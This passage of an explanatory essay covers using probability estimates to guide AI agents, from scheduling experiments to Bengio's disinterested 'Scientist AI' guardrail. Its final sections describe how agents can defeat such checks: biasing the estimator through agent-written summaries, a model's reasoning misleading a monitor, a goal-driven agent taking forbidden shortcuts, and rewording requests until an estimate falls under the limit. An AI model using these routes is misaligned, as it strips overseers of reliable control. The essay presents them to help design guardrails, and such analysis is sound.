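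One test of this idea used a simulated coding job with 46 possible states, where each move takes time, measured in minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description and estimated the probability of each move's possible outcomes. A standard algorithm then found the moves with the lowest expected time. In other runs, a Claude model chose the moves itself.

| How the moves were chosen | Minutes per task |
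|---|---|
| Program using the model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Program using the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Model, quick judgment | 32.96 |
| Model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Program that also tracks the probabilities of hidden facts | 27.9 |
| Program that treats its likeliest guess about hidden facts as certain | 238.8 |
| Program that knows the hidden facts | 18.82 |

The model's estimates were as useful as the truth, and the program took 7% to 9% less time than the models did when choosing for themselves. The program that acted on its most likely guess got stuck repeating itself, which supports keeping the uncertainty in the calculation instead of treating the most likely guess as certain.

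Four things limit what can be concluded from the 29.94. Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, so another Claude model may have estimated them well because it shares the same assumptions. The reasoned choices came from an older model, Claude Opus 5, so a newer one might narrow the gap. Vatsa and Eiers designed the states to contain all the information needed for a good decision, which real jobs rarely provide. The models that chose for themselves didn't have to write down probabilities first, and a model that did might have matched the program.

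Rough estimates can work as well as exact ones because an error matters only if it moves the estimate across a decision threshold. Vatsa and Eiers give an example from software testing at Mozilla, where a failed test may signal a real fault or a random glitch. Let b be the probability of a real fault. Ignoring the failure wastes two hours of a developer's time if the fault is real, withdrawing the change wastes one hour if it isn't, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. On average, ignoring the failure takes the least time when 2b < 0.25, or b < 0.125, and withdrawing the change takes the least when 1 − b < 0.25, or b > 0.75. Estimating 0.3 instead of 0.5 therefore doesn't affect the decision, but estimating 0.8 instead of 0.7 leads to withdrawing a change that a person should have looked at.

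This happened with Mozilla's own data. When the program was most confident of a fault, it was right 72% of the time, just under the 75% required for withdrawing. Recalibrating the evidence behind its estimates cut the average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16. However, when an open language model received the same prices and probabilities and chose the action, its decisions averaged $13.23, as did a rule to rerun the test once and then ask a person. The program's advantage in the simulated world didn't carry over to real failures.

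Vatsa and Eiers got their most striking results in simulated phone support, where a program following the computed plan raised one model's success from 31 of 114 cases to 102. The probabilities contributed little to this gain, since the system still solved 97 cases with the checks in random order. On its own, the model usually failed by passing the customer to a human too early, and the program kept it working through the checks.

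### Agents that share probabilities

When several agents each see part of the evidence, one agent can use another's probability as an input. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that tell each other their preferred action with agents that share probabilities.

In their simplest model, three hidden values a, b and c are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees a and c, and Bob sees b. The probability that "yes" is the right answer is

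0.5 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc.

Suppose a and c are +1 and b is −1, so the true probability is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 45% and "no" is the better answer. Alice doesn't know b, so she starts at 70%. Bob works out from her 70% that a is +1, adds what he knows and replies 55%. He would have said 85% if b were +1, so Alice can tell that b is −1. She then calculates 45% and switches to "no".

If Alice and Bob share only their preferred answers, both say "yes". Bob would have said "yes" for either value of b, so Alice learns nothing and sticks with the wrong answer. This happens in a quarter of all cases.

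The advantage depends on Bob reporting accurately. Suppose he overstates his 55% as 72%. Of the reports Alice expects from him, 85% is the closest, so she concludes that b is +1, calculates a probability of 95% and chooses "yes". Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from past exchanges can repair such distortions, as long as Bob still reports different numbers when his beliefs differ. A bias that varied with his incentives would be harder to correct.

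They then gave pairs of language models different views of a maze. Sharing stated probabilities often helped no more than naming a preferred move, but corrected probabilities consistently improved decisions across the models tested. Developers can therefore expect little benefit from having agents exchange uncorrected probabilities.

### An estimator with no stake in the outcome

Correcting a biased probability estimate requires a record of past errors. Another approach is to train an estimator that never benefits from giving one answer over another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, so that a program could block the action if the probability exceeded some limit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a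 Disinterested AI Predictor* that such a system could be safe.

Their predictor learns to explain a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its answers never feed back into its training. The data also distinguish facts from claims. If a configuration file describes a volume as "staging only", the predictor would learn that someone wrote this and have to estimate whether it is true. The aim is to stop the predictor from adopting the goals and wishful statements in its training text.

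A guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the agent releases an answer or takes an action with the odds if it holds back. If the chance of harm is 1% when the agent holds back and 5% when it acts, the odds rise from 1/99 to 5/95, a factor of 5.2. The guardrail blocks the action if the logarithm of that factor, about 1.65 here, exceeds a chosen limit.

The safety argument is that one wrong answer rarely causes the kind of disaster Bengio and colleagues have in mind, so a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Such predictors should be very rare among all possible ones, and nothing in the training rewards them, so training is unlikely to produce one. The proof depends on assumptions, and the design is incomplete because the paper specifies how the sorting of claims from facts should behave but gives no finished method. The argument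 also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power. The deletion at PocketOS looks more like an honest mistake than a coordinated deception, so a predictor could meet the standard and still get that case wrong.

Earlier simulations show how an estimator with no motive to misstate risk can still fail. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an agent repeatedly chose between options that could kill it, while a guardrail blocked those whose estimated risk exceeded a limit. One guardrail, which averaged over the possible explanations of past outcomes, prevented every death when the limit was strict, but the agent died often when the limit was looser. Another usually overestimated risk across all options, but with some settings it usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

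*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that an external filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt. It adds that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, there seems little reason to use the untrusted agent at all. The objection is strongest when someone deliberately disguises a harmful request. A filter that misses some disguised attacks could still catch an agent that is about to delete a volume it hasn't checked.

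### How separate the estimator is

The best reason to expect an outside estimator to help is that it has no plan of its own to defend. Claude Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when a questioner asked why it was going ahead, and an outside estimator would have no such inconsistency to explain away. This remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments gave an agent a goal that conflicted with the evidence and then compared its own estimate with one from outside. A suitable test could use So's company documents, with one model rating the risks without seeing the profit goal and another receiving the ratings and deciding.

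An estimator built on the same model as the agent shares its blind spots. Ding and colleagues corrected the agent's own confidence, but the correction can't change how the answers rank, so an error that the model makes with unusual confidence stays near the top. Kaddour and colleagues likewise found that a second copy of a model was overconfident about work it hadn't done itself. Suppose that in 10% of cases an agent wrongly judges a deletion to be safe, and that a checker makes the same kind of mistake equally often. Both will be wrong in 1% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but in 5% if the checker repeats half of the agent's mistakes because it learned from the same data.

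Separate weights don't help much if the estimator has the same goal as the acting agent. The belief model in Agent-BRACE is given the goal, starts from the same weights as the policy model and gets part of its reward when the policy model succeeds. In these games, true claims usually help the player win, so the incentive does little damage. In a job where an optimistic claim would let the agent take a forbidden shortcut, the same reward would favor optimism. An estimator usually needs to be told which facts matter, but a developer can do that without mentioning the goal, for example by asking how likely it is that any live service uses a particular volume.

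The agent can also bias the estimate if it writes the summary that the estimator reads, because a goal that distorted the agent's reading of the facts will distort the summary too. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in much the same way. An estimator should therefore read the original logs and documentation, even though this takes longer.

Finally, an agent that can request more than one estimate can keep asking until it gets a favorable one, because models' estimates vary by several percentage points from one request to the next. If the estimate for a risky action has a 20% chance of falling below the limit each time, an agent that rewords its request and tries five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of getting permission, even if the estimator is impartial. The program that enforces the limit has to count those attempts as one request and keep the earlier answers.
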